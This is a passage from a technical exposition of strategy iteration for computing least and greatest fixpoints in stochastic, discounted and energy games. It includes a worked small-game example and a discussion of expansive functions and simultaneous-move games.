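| Least | from above | Min | yes |
| Least | from below | Max | no |
| Greatest | from below | Max | yes |
| Greatest | from above | Min | no |

The test is necessary whenever other fixpoints may lie between the starting values and the desired fixpoint. In the directions without a test, the player must keep the old choice when a new one is only equally good.

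For V, the greatest fixpoint gives the values of the game in which an endless play pays 1 instead of 0. Each round now evaluates νV_σ or νV_τ. The linear program that maximises Σ a(v) subject to a ≤ V_σ(a) is correct here, although it gave wrong payoffs for the original game.

In the small game, suppose that Max starts by moving from x to r. The run from below is:

| Step | m | x | r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
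| Evaluate σ(x) = r | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | no switch; m and x can rise together |
| Add 3/5 at m and x | 4/5 | 4/5 | 1/5 | x switches to m |
| Evaluate σ(x) = m | 4/5 | 4/5 | 1/2 | no set of nodes can rise |

The search for nodes whose values can rise starts from all nodes with values below 1 and applies the deletion rules for the decrease set, with Max and Min exchanged. The increase is at most 3/5 because Min can move from m to the 4/5 sink.

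When iterating from above, Min can start by moving from m to x. Endless plays then give Max a payoff of 1 at both nodes, so Min switches to the 4/5 sink. The second evaluation gives (4/5, 4/5, 1/2) without a test.

### Discounted games

If each step multiplies later values by a factor λ < 1, the function is a contraction and has only one fixpoint, so strategy iteration reaches it from above or from below without a test. Payoffs in a discounted game may lie outside [0, 1], but they are bounded, so we can shift and rescale them to fit.

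Bacci and colleagues use this for a discounted distance, in which later differences between two states count for less. Their algorithm for λ < 1 omits the test and stops at the first fixpoint it reaches. In the example with free choices, the equation d(s, t) = d(s, t) becomes d(s, t) = λ · d(s, t), whose only solution is 0.

### Where the conditions fail

A small change to energy games makes the function expansive. Suppose a battery holds at most 10 units and any further energy is lost. We can use the values 0 to 10 for the required energy and 11 for "impossible". Across an edge of weight +4, a requirement of 10 at the next node becomes 6, but 11 stays 11 because no amount of energy helps, so a difference of 1 grows to 5. Baldan and colleagues' theorems don't cover this problem, yet Brim and Chaloupka's algorithm solves it by strategy iteration with the same rule about ties. Non-expansiveness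 is therefore sufficient for the method to work but not always necessary.

Equations from program analysis can also be expansive, as when a program doubles a variable in a loop. Adjé and colleagues work with real numbers instead of an MV-chain, and test whether a fixpoint is the least by looking for a direction in which all values can fall. At (4/5, 4/5, 1/2) in the small game, small changes must satisfy h_m = min(h_x, 0), h_x = h_m and h_r = h_m/2. The direction (−1, −1, −1/2) solves these equations, so the fixpoint is not the least. Unlike the decrease set, this direction also lowers r, at half the rate of m and x.

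For expansive functions, their test rules out only smaller fixpoints that are nearby. The least fixpoint may be much lower, as in the earlier example of a monotone function with fixpoints 0, 1/2 and 1. Adjé and colleagues note that a method by Gawlitza and Seidl, which improves Max's choices, finds the least fixpoint for some expansive functions.

The set of components at each coordinate must be finite too. If Min could choose any of the constants 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, there would always be a better choice and the run would never end. Games with simultaneous moves have this difficulty because a player may choose any probability p for a move. Restricting p to the ends of its range, as with couplings, doesn't work because Max chooses p to maximise the smallest of several linear functions, one for each reply, whereas Min chooses a coupling to minimise a single linear function. For example, the smaller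 of p and 1 − p is largest at p = 1/2, and in general the best p changes with the current values.
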